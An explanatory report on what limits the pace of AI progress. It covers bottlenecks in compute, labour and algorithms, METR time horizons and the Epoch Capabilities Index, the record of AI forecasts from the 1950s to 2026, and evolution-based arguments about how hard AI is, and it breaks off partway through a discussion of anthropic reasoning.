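# What limits the pace of AI progress, and why general-purpose AI might advance slowly

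## How AI progress is produced and measured, and what a bottleneck is

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks, unlike a system that only plays chess or reads X-rays. Researchers have pursued it since the 1950s, and for decades it failed to arrive when its pioneers predicted. Proposed explanations include the difficulty of the problem, human minds being poorly suited to it, bad tools, and shortages of computing power, data or ideas. Large language models learn from very large amounts of text and can now write software and work through long tasks on a computer. They have improved quickly on many measures in the 2020s, so an explanation of slow progress now also has to account for this apparent speedup.

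"AI progress" can mean improvement in what the best systems can do, or the spread of AI through the economy, which includes how many firms use it, what they use it for, and whether it changes output or employment. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a set of economic models of AI that speeds up AI research. One part of their model produces AI capabilities and another turns capabilities into economic output. They also note that companies might keep employing people for a research job that AI could do at the same cost, because adoption is slow or regulation prevents the change. Adoption does affect capability, since income from users pays for more chips. But a hospital that takes three years to buy software has little effect on what next year's models can do, so this report uses "AI progress" to mean progress in capability.

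### What goes into a better model

AI models are produced in two stages. First, researchers look for better algorithms, such as a new model design or a more efficient way to train it. This takes labour, a growing amount of help from existing AI models, and computing power, or "compute". Researchers use experiment compute to test ideas and inference compute to run the AI models that help them. In the second stage, a company combines its algorithms with data and training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The resulting model can then help with the next round of research. Cunningham and colleagues call this cycle the core feedback loop.

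Experiment compute and training compute are easy to confuse because they often use the same kind of chip. Experiment compute goes to testing ideas. For example, a researcher who suspects that a change to the training method will help might train two small models, one with the change and one without, and compare them. If the result looks good, the researcher repeats the test with larger models. Training compute goes to the large model the company plans to use, which it trains after settling on a method. While a chip is busy with one of these jobs, it is not available for the other or for serving customers.

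Algorithmic progress means reaching the same capability with less compute. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The training time needed to match it at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Suppose a company trains a new model with four times the compute of its last one, using methods that now need only a third as much compute for a given result. Its effective compute has grown twelvefold, because the old methods would have needed twelve times the last model's compute to produce the new one. This measure conveniently combines hardware and algorithmic gains in one number, but it assumes that a better method helps by the same factor at every size of training run, which may be wrong.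 Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that much algorithmic progress depends on scale, with some methods becoming useful only in very large training runs. If so, a company whose training compute stopped growing would also find fewer algorithmic gains, and the two factors would not be independent.

### Bottlenecks, costs, delays and limits

A bottleneck is an input or step whose shortage limits the whole process, so that improving the others brings little. The test is to imagine doubling each input or step in turn. A bakery with ten bakers and one small oven would gain almost nothing from ten more bakers but a great deal from a second oven, so the oven is the bottleneck. With enough ovens, the bakery would be short of bakers instead. Whether something is a bottleneck therefore depends on how much there is of everything else, and this can change from one year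 to the next.

An input can be expensive without being a bottleneck. If the price of chips doubles, an AI company pays more, or buys fewer and tries to make up the difference with better algorithms. Progress then costs more, but chips are a bottleneck only if more researchers, better algorithms and more data cannot make up for the shortage. People often argue that because AI experiments are expensive, more researchers will not help. That conclusion needs separate evidence that additional researchers cannot make up for running fewer experiments.

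A one-off delay moves a result to a later date without changing the pace afterwards. A permit that takes six months, for example, makes one data centre six months late. A delay that recurs in every round of work is more serious, because it can limit the pace itself and so become a bottleneck. If each generation of models needed three months of training that nobody could shorten, and each generation had to build on the last, no company could complete more than four generations in a year, however fast its researchers worked.

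An absolute limit is a ceiling that no amount of any input can raise, unlike a bottleneck, which more of the scarce input would relieve. Cunningham and colleagues consider one possible absolute limit, a hard ceiling on model capabilities, under which algorithms could keep getting more efficient while capabilities stayed the same.

Amdahl's law gives the arithmetic of bottlenecks in its simplest form. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the point in the 1960s about machines with many processors, but it applies to any job with several parts:

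speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If half of a ten-hour job becomes ten times faster, that half takes half an hour instead of five hours. The other half still takes five hours, so the whole job takes five and a half hours and is about 1.8 times faster. Even if the improved half took no time at all, the job would be only twice as fast, because the other half would still take five hours.

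The law assumes that a job needs a fixed amount of each step, but research is more flexible. If AI makes programming take almost no time, researchers might write more careful analysis code and learn more from each experiment, or spend longer choosing which ones to run, instead of writing the same programs as before and waiting for their experiments. How much this helps depends on whether the inputs, here programming and experiments, are substitutes or complements. Substitutes can replace each other, like gas and electric heating, while complements are useful only together, like left and right shoes. Most pairs of inputs lie somewhere in between, and economists measure where with a number called the elasticity of substitution.

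For Cunningham and colleagues, whether an input can become a bottleneck depends on how well other inputs can replace it. They list human labour (if AI can do only some parts of research), compute (for experiments, running AI assistants and training) and data as candidates. Davidson asks whether better labour can do the work of more labour and more compute together, or whether the need for experiments limits progress. The answer could change over time, because inputs that replace each other well in moderate amounts may do so badly once one has grown a hundredfold and the other has not. A bottleneck could therefore appear later even if progress is fast now.

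### Measuring capability by the length of tasks

We need a way to measure AI progress before we can say that something slows it. The obvious measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a score, but each benchmark is useful only for a short period. Older models all score zero on a test that is hard enough for today's models, and within a year or two the newest models may all score close to 100%. Researchers have developed two main measures that cover a longer period.

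The first is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and used more than 800 timed attempts by skilled people to work out how long the tasks take. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a financial testing tool with specialised chip code takes eight hours. Thirteen AI models then tried the tasks. For each model the researchers fitted a curve that relates the chance of success, P, to the human time, t:

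log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t)

α reflects the model's ability, and β reflects how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the value of t at which the curve crosses 50%. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

A time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model works on its own. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a model has an even chance of completing each two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had varied results on the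 rest.

The human times also come from people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues took tasks from METR's own code, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. An eight-hour task in the suite may take an hour for someone who knows the code.

By 2026 the models were becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. In January METR (2026) moved to a larger suite, but it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it added tasks that take people far longer. With the November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to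 measure. On the plot that the update replaced, horizons had been doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Doubling every four months multiplies the horizon eightfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold when it doubles every seven months.

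The trend in METR's time horizons seems more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no human completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of ten hours might be anywhere from about 4 hours to 23. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR happened to give harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that the analysis could not address.

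The horizons also apply to work that a computer can check. The models did worse on the tasks in METR's November update that call for judgement. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America also reports.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The second yardstick combines many benchmarks into one score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which the research group Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It borrows from the statistics of school testing. Each model m has a capability C, each benchmark b has a difficulty D, and the gap between them predicts the score:

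score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and α_b sets how steep it is for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model two units above that difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models' capabilities can then be compared even if the models were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that enough other models have scores that link the benchmarks.

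The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as they are for degrees Celsius. The published index fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). On the original scale, the best models improved roughly linearly, gaining about 0.55 units a year, which is close to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

A single number can't show how a model's abilities vary across tasks, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Some Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one that involves images. Still, the ECI seems fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between the ECI and an index built from different benchmarks.

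### Why "fast" and "slow" depend on the scale

The ECI and time horizons are closely related measures, though progress looks steadier on the ECI, which rises in a straight line while time horizons grow exponentially. Ho and colleagues found that the ECI score accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. A constant yearly gain in the ECI therefore corresponds to a constant doubling time for the time horizon, in this case four to five months.

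Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that neither picture is right, because no measure of AI capability has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but ten points on the ECI may not be the same amount of improvement at the bottom of the scale as at the top. The spacing comes from the choice of S-shaped curve, and other curves fit the data about equally well. People also design new benchmarks to tell the current models apart, so a bend in the line may come from the benchmarks instead of the models.

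Minutes and hours measure human time, and treating them as units of ability gives odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If ability rises in proportion to minutes, that single update was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that a doubling of the horizon might instead be one ordinary step up in difficulty, because the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially as the task gets harder for them. On METR's tasks, a doubling corresponded to solving about six percentage points more of the suite.

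Counting in doublings does not fully solve the problem either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems and estimated how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They dispute how much progress a given increase in the horizon represents, but not that the horizon has grown exponentially.

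Claims that progress has sped up also depend on the scale. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Doubling the rate on the ECI means gaining twice as many points per year, which is twice the progress only if every point represents the same amount of progress. Lewis has a similar doubt about the acceleration that both measures show in 2024. New tests of multi-step reasoning came into use at about the time that companies released models trained to reason in steps, and tests that suit the newest models can make steady progress look like acceleration. Lewis admits that the evidence for this is far from conclusive,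 but the possibility makes the agreement between the two measures weaker confirmation than it looks.

The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of units. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons at 80% success, converted from ECI scores, with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI on their own internal work. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap of that size would delay a given milestone without slowing the trend, and Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that performance rose at similar rates on tidy and messy tasks. But Naam reports that from June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. Five months of data from one company is thin evidence of a slower trend, but it does cover work that companies want done.

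Lewis thinks economic measures may be the least bad summary of where AI stands, because people know what a dollar or a job is worth. But they are a flawed measure of capability because they mix what AI can do with how people use it. Time horizons grew from about one hour to about five over 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of software engineers went from finding a 20% productivity loss with AI to finding, with many caveats, a 20% gain, and neither trend could have been worked out from the other.

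The objection allows that one model is better than another, and it does not apply to quantities with real units, such as compute or calendar time. Effective compute is useful for this reason, although ten times the effective compute does not make a model ten times as capable. Claims about bottlenecks are also safest in real units. The claim that doubling the number of researchers would bring little progress is hard to test when "little" refers to points on an index. Saying that it would bring the next model forward by one month is at least a claim about calendar time. So is a forecast that machines will be able to do a particular task by a particular year, and AI's pioneers made many such forecasts.

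## Has AI progress been slower than expected?

Whether AI progress has been slower than expected depends on who made the forecast and when. AI took decades longer to become general than some of its founders predicted, but since about 2020 it has passed many milestones earlier than AI researchers and professional forecasters expected.

### The founders' predictions

Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, who helped found the field in the 1950s, made the best-known early predictions. In a 1957 talk, Simon said that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". He expected that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He set no deadline for this, but he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music of real aesthetic value. A computer first beat the reigning world chess champion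 in a match in 1997, 30 years after his deadline.

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, doubts that this was a prediction of human-level AI. Simon went on to say that people would keep an advantage in some jobs, including some manual work, problem-solving and face-to-face services. But that reservation was about which jobs it would make economic sense to leave to people. Simon put no such limit on what machines would be able to do, and his forecast of their abilities was badly wrong in 1980.

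Minsky was more cautious in 1961, writing that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". By 1967 he was convinced that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quotes him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied having said it. The article also credits a robot called Shakey with feats far beyond its abilities, so the quotation is poor evidence of what anyone in the field believed.

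The mathematician I. J. Good expected AI to start an explosive advance in science, and in 1962 he guessed that this would happen in 1978. In 1970 he estimated that a machine cleverer than any person would arrive in 1994, give or take ten years.

Not everyone in the field shared this optimism. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no forecast of general-purpose AI, and only five of the 65 published forecasts in one collection were made by AI scientists before 1971. Some early researchers were more doubtful, including Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who said in 1961 that pattern recognition and judgement were unusually difficult for computers and might need a different type of machine.

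The earliest known survey, from 1972, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would show adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said in more than 50. More than half were too optimistic, since no computer had reached that level by 2022. Simon and Minsky were among the more optimistic people in the field.

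### The disappointments of the 1970s and 1980s

The first big disappointment was in translation. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text or was likely to soon, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation research. Three years later Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book that proved limits on what simple neural networks could do, and funding for neural networks almost disappeared as well.

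In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI for Britain's Science Research Council. The British government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. Lighthill attributed the field's poor results partly to the combinatorial explosion. Many AI programs searched through sequences of steps for one that would solve a problem, and the number of sequences multiplies with each extra step. With ten options at every step, a five-step problem has 100,000 possible sequences and a ten-step problem has 10 billion. A computer a thousand times as fast could search only three steps further.

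This explains why a program could do well in a demonstration and fail on anything realistic. Danny Hillis, a computer scientist who saw MIT's AI laboratory growing rapidly in 1974, recalled that a few years later its methods did not seem to work on larger problems. For the same reason, faster computers alone would have helped little. Researchers needed a way to ignore nearly all the options, and they did not have a good one for most problems.

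AI became fashionable again in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that captured a specialist's knowledge of one narrow subject. The computer maker DEC used one called R1 to configure customers' orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Engineers built these systems by interviewing experts and writing their knowledge down as rules. This was slow, partly because experts often can't explain how they reach a decision, and rules for configuring computers are no use for diagnosing an illness. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, called the problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Many expert systems proved expensive to maintain, and the boom ended in the late 1980s.

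Some researchers at the time thought a shortage of ideas was limiting progress. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, said in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and needed the Einsteins first. In 1984 Minsky and Roger Schank argued that expert systems used programming techniques that were mostly 20 years old, which cheaper computers had made practical. On this account, further progress would require better ideas, since the recent gains had come from hardware.

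The 1980s are weaker evidence than the 1960s that progress toward general-purpose AI was slower than expected. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement was mainly about useful narrow products. Most of the investors who lost money in the late 1980s had not been promised general-purpose AI. The collection contains only three forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, which were all extrapolations of computing power and not closely related to expert systems.

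### Hanson's survey of progress in subfields

In *AI Progress Estimate*, the economist Robin Hanson, an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, tried to avoid the founders' mistake by asking about the past. Hanson went back to a conference on probability in AI in 2012 and asked a few people with 20 years in the field what share of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability it had covered in that time. They said about 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration, and Hanson's own estimate was the same.

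Hanson kept asking people at conferences and private events until 2017, and eventually collected answers from about 15 experts. Most of the answers were close to the first ones. Melanie Mitchell gave 5% for reasoning by analogy, and Murray Shanahan gave 10% for knowledge representation, the study of how to store facts in a form a program can use.

AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists exceptions at both ends. Aaron Dollar put progress in robotic grasping at less than 1%, and Thore Husfeldt put progress in explanations that humans can understand at less than 0.5%. Claire Cardie gave 20% for natural language processing. Boi Faltings said that programs for constraint satisfaction (finding a solution that meets a set of conditions, as in timetabling) had already passed human level 20 years earlier.

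Hanson inferred that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps many centuries. A field that covers 5% of the distance in 20 years would need another 380 years at the same speed, and one that covers 10% would need another 180.

This method has some advantages. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, and a question about the past gives them less room for wishful thinking. Hanson also asked about each field as people had conceived it 20 years earlier. Otherwise researchers might judge AI only by the problems on which it had happened to do well.

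But Hanson asked only 15 people, and he did so in conversation. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, suggests that he may have reached people in slow subfields or researchers who are hard to impress, or that people may have tended to agree with him. Grace also considers the possibility that both this question and direct questions about dates are too hard for the answers to mean anything.

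A larger survey of machine learning researchers in 2016 asked a similar question. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates both sets of answers and finds that Hanson's imply a median of 372 years from 2020 to human-level AI, while those from 2016 imply 36. The 2016 respondents gave the same estimate when asked directly for a date, so the form of the question probably doesn't explain much of the gap. Experience explains some of it. The 2016 respondents with at least 20 years in their subfield implied 142 years, though there were only eight of them, and those with less than 10 years implied 24.

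AI Impacts suggests veterans may give longer estimates because most of the progress was recent. Someone who joined a field in 1996 would average the fast years with many slow ones. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress was accelerating. Even in Hanson's small sample, the three reports of a steady pace all date from 2012, while the four reports of acceleration date from 2014 to 2016.

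The extrapolation also assumes that progress follows a straight line. Suppose a field needs some quantity to grow about a thousandfold, and the quantity doubles every two years. After ten years it has grown 32-fold, which is 3% of the way. At that average rate the rest would take more than 300 years, but if the doubling continues it will take ten. Grace points out that the people Hanson asked may think of steady exponential growth as a steady pace, so they might not have called this acceleration.

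The computing power available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold in the 20 years before Hanson's first question, so the 5 to 10% progress was made with rapidly growing inputs. Continuing at that pace for 372 years would mean repeating this growth more than 18 times, which would multiply computing power by about 10⁵⁶. More careful assumptions about chip prices and economic growth, which imply slower growth, still give a factor of 10⁵³. OpenAI used roughly 10²³ operations to train the language model GPT-3 in 2020, so even the lower factor would allow a training run of 10⁷⁶ operations, vastly more computation than evolution needed to produce human brains.

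The argument is strong if AI progress depends mainly on computing power, but much weaker if the shortage is of ideas, because researchers wouldn't know how to use the extra computing power. Physical limits would also stop hardware growth long before 10⁷⁶ operations. The estimate of 372 years would still be unsupported, because without hardware growth there would be no reason to expect the pace of 1992 to 2012 to continue.

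Later progress in the subfields is better evidence than either calculation. Mitchell had studied analogies using puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?" In an informal trial in the early 2020s, a language model not designed for such puzzles solved nine out of ten. Natural language processing has plainly advanced by much more than another 20% of the original distance. Explanation has also advanced, at least in simple cases. In 2022, five years after Husfeldt's answer, ChatGPT could explain a program's moves in a computer game. Progress in robotic grasping is harder to measure and seems to have been smaller.

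The 5 to 10% estimate may still have been fair for the 20 years up to 2012. The mistake was to expect similar progress over the next 20 years and to assume that each subfield would advance separately. Large language models improved at analogy, translation, question answering and explanation together, without the hand-built knowledge representations that researchers had expected to need.

### Forecasts that were too slow

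In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would have a 50% chance of reaching each of 32 milestones. Scott Alexander checked their answers in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and found that they had held up well. Six milestones came earlier than the median forecast, and six came later or were overdue. The researchers had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and it did. They had expected it to beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds* by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021 or 2022, but it had done neither by the time he checked.

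Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and this time the forecasts were much too slow. Nine of the 32 milestones had come early by 2023. None could have been late by then, because every median forecast was for 2024 or later, so comparing early and late arrivals is a little unfair. But the experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. If their probabilities had been right, we would expect about three such surprises.

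Some of the milestones that experts were asked to forecast in 2022 had already been reached. They expected an AI to beat top poker players in 2027, but one had done so in 2019. ChatGPT reached five more milestones about three months after the survey closed, though the experts had expected these to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suspects that many respondents had no worked-out view and picked a number of years that sounded reasonable. People who always say that a moderately hard problem is six years away will be right six years before it is solved but far off three months before. The two surveys, taken six years apart, partly fit this pattern, since the typical forecast date moved three years later.

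The answers also depended heavily on the wording. In 2016 the experts expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but to be capable of taking over every occupation only by 2138. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace and colleagues, reports that by 2023 these dates had moved earlier, to 2047 and 2116. It is hard to say what the experts expected when their dates for almost the same event were about 70 years apart, let alone whether progress has been slower than they expected.

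Professional and serious amateur forecasters did no better on AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran a tournament with 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. Participants gave probabilities for outcomes including scores on three AI benchmarks and the year AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached the gold standard in July 2025. Experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across all four results, experts had given the actual outcome an average probability of about 25% and superforecasters about 10%.

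The forecasters' underestimates of AI progress don't seem to reflect a general pessimism about technology. In the same tournament, both groups were too optimistic about clean energy. The superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, also found that forecasters underestimated AI progress in contests between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that one group of superforecasters underestimated benchmark progress by the widest margins, while Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did best.

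The institute now runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported its first results, which were mostly far more conservative than the predictions of AI company heads. In October 2026, Todd scored some of the panel's forecasts and several others in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The table adds a forecast from the panel's spring survey, published in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

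| Subject | Forecast | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | Apparently September 2026, though formal validation of the result could take several years | Todd |
| Score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
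| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above the panel's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 | Todd |
| Longest time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |

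The forecasters disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the programming benchmark by 2030. They still seem to have underestimated the pace of progress, but by much less than the other superforecasters.

Todd also gives two reasons for forecasting progress that was too slow. First, it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd misjudged how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. This is the same straight-line mistake as in Hanson's survey, but on a much shorter timescale.

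Todd chose which forecasts to score, and had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so the sample is not neutral. It does include some forecasts that proved accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and there have been none.

We can't infer from these short-range errors how far off the longer forecasts are. In spring 2026 the panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, with 2050 as the median date if it happens. To meet the definition, an AI system has to outperform nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Someone could underestimate the results on every benchmark in the table and still be right that artificial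 general intelligence will take decades. Since the previous summer, however, experts and superforecasters have raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Some recent forecasts, many from people close to the technology, have instead expected progress too soon. Todd finds that the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within about two years, also ran ahead of events. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped to write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of its pace, and raised this to about 75% in July 2026. *AI 2027* was one of the most aggressive scenarios published, so progress at three-quarters of its pace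 would still be very fast.

Even optimists' forecasts have sometimes been too low. The blog Planned Obsolescence reported that its December 2024 predictions for the end of 2025 had been somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue.

The forecasts that most clearly expected progress too soon are about whole jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, marks the forecast as missed. It also marks as missed three of the other four forecasts it has settled, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site collects the most attention-grabbing predictions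 it can find, and five of those can't show how accurate forecasters are in general.

Driverless cars also arrived later than predicted. Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but this did not happen. Driverless taxis now operate in some cities, but people still do nearly all the world's driving.

Slow adoption partly explains the case of radiology, since a hospital may keep its radiologists even when software reads some scans better, and radiologists also do other work. The delay with self-driving cars is stronger evidence about AI's capabilities. A car that drives well on an ordinary day must still handle rare events, such as a police officer waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road, and a single mistake can kill someone. A language model, by contrast, can fail at many mathematics problems and still be impressive for the ones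 it solves.

AI progress was slower than expected mainly before about 2012. From the 1950s until then, general-purpose AI developed much more slowly than its most famous founders predicted, and more than half of the scientists in the 1972 survey also expected faster progress. In the 2020s, progress has fallen short of the boldest forecasts and been slower than expected in some physical and safety-critical work, but it has exceeded what most researchers and forecasters expected. An explanation of the slow decades also has to account for the fast years that followed. That is hard to do with a fixed cause, such as the difficulty of the problem or the limits of the human mind, because neither changed around 2012.

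## How hard is the problem itself?

The difficulty of the problem can't explain why progress sped up, but it could explain why building general-purpose AI has taken decades. It could also slow progress again if the hardest part is yet to come. One way to judge the difficulty is to compare engineers with evolution, which has produced intelligence once. Another is to look at what current AI models can't do and ask whether the methods behind them lack an essential idea.

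### The argument from evolution

Evolution produced human intelligence by blind trial and error. Engineers can plan ahead, use theory and borrow ideas from nature, so they should be able to produce it much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the situation to flight, since birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar argument in 2010. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, broke the argument down into four premises:

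1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so is not extremely hard for evolution.
3. If it is not extremely hard for evolution, then human-level AI is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If human-level AI is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably build it before too long.

The first premise is well established, and Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant the fourth. But "before too long" is vague, so we can't tell from even a sound version of the argument whether to expect human-level AI after 30 years of work or 150.

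The third premise depends on how engineers compare with evolution as problem-solvers. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are hard for evolution but fairly easy for a modern civilisation. Evolution tries small random changes in huge populations over vast numbers of generations. People get far fewer attempts but can choose them. If people's approach usually works better, a problem's difficulty for evolution is an upper bound on its difficulty for engineers. But that assumption needs evidence from outside the argument, and anyone already confident that engineers can solve extremely hard problems does not need the comparison with evolution.

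Another version of the argument relies less on human ingenuity. It replaces the last two premises with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to rerun the relevant part of evolution. Both versions need the second premise.

### The selection effect

Shulman and Bostrom think the second premise is the weak point, even though it seems obvious. Suppose that intelligence evolves on most planets with life, or that it takes so much luck that it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, every civilisation that looks into its own history will find that intelligence evolved on its planet. Finding that it evolved on ours therefore doesn't tell us which case we are in.

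The fact that bats and dolphins have sonar suggests that it isn't extremely hard to evolve, because if it were, we would probably be living on a planet without it. We can't infer the same about intelligence from the fact that it evolved here, because we could only be living on a planet where it did.

How much this matters depends on how we should reason from the fact that we exist, which philosophers have not settled. Shulman and Bostrom consider two rules. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were picked at random from a group of observers, such as all intelligent beings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

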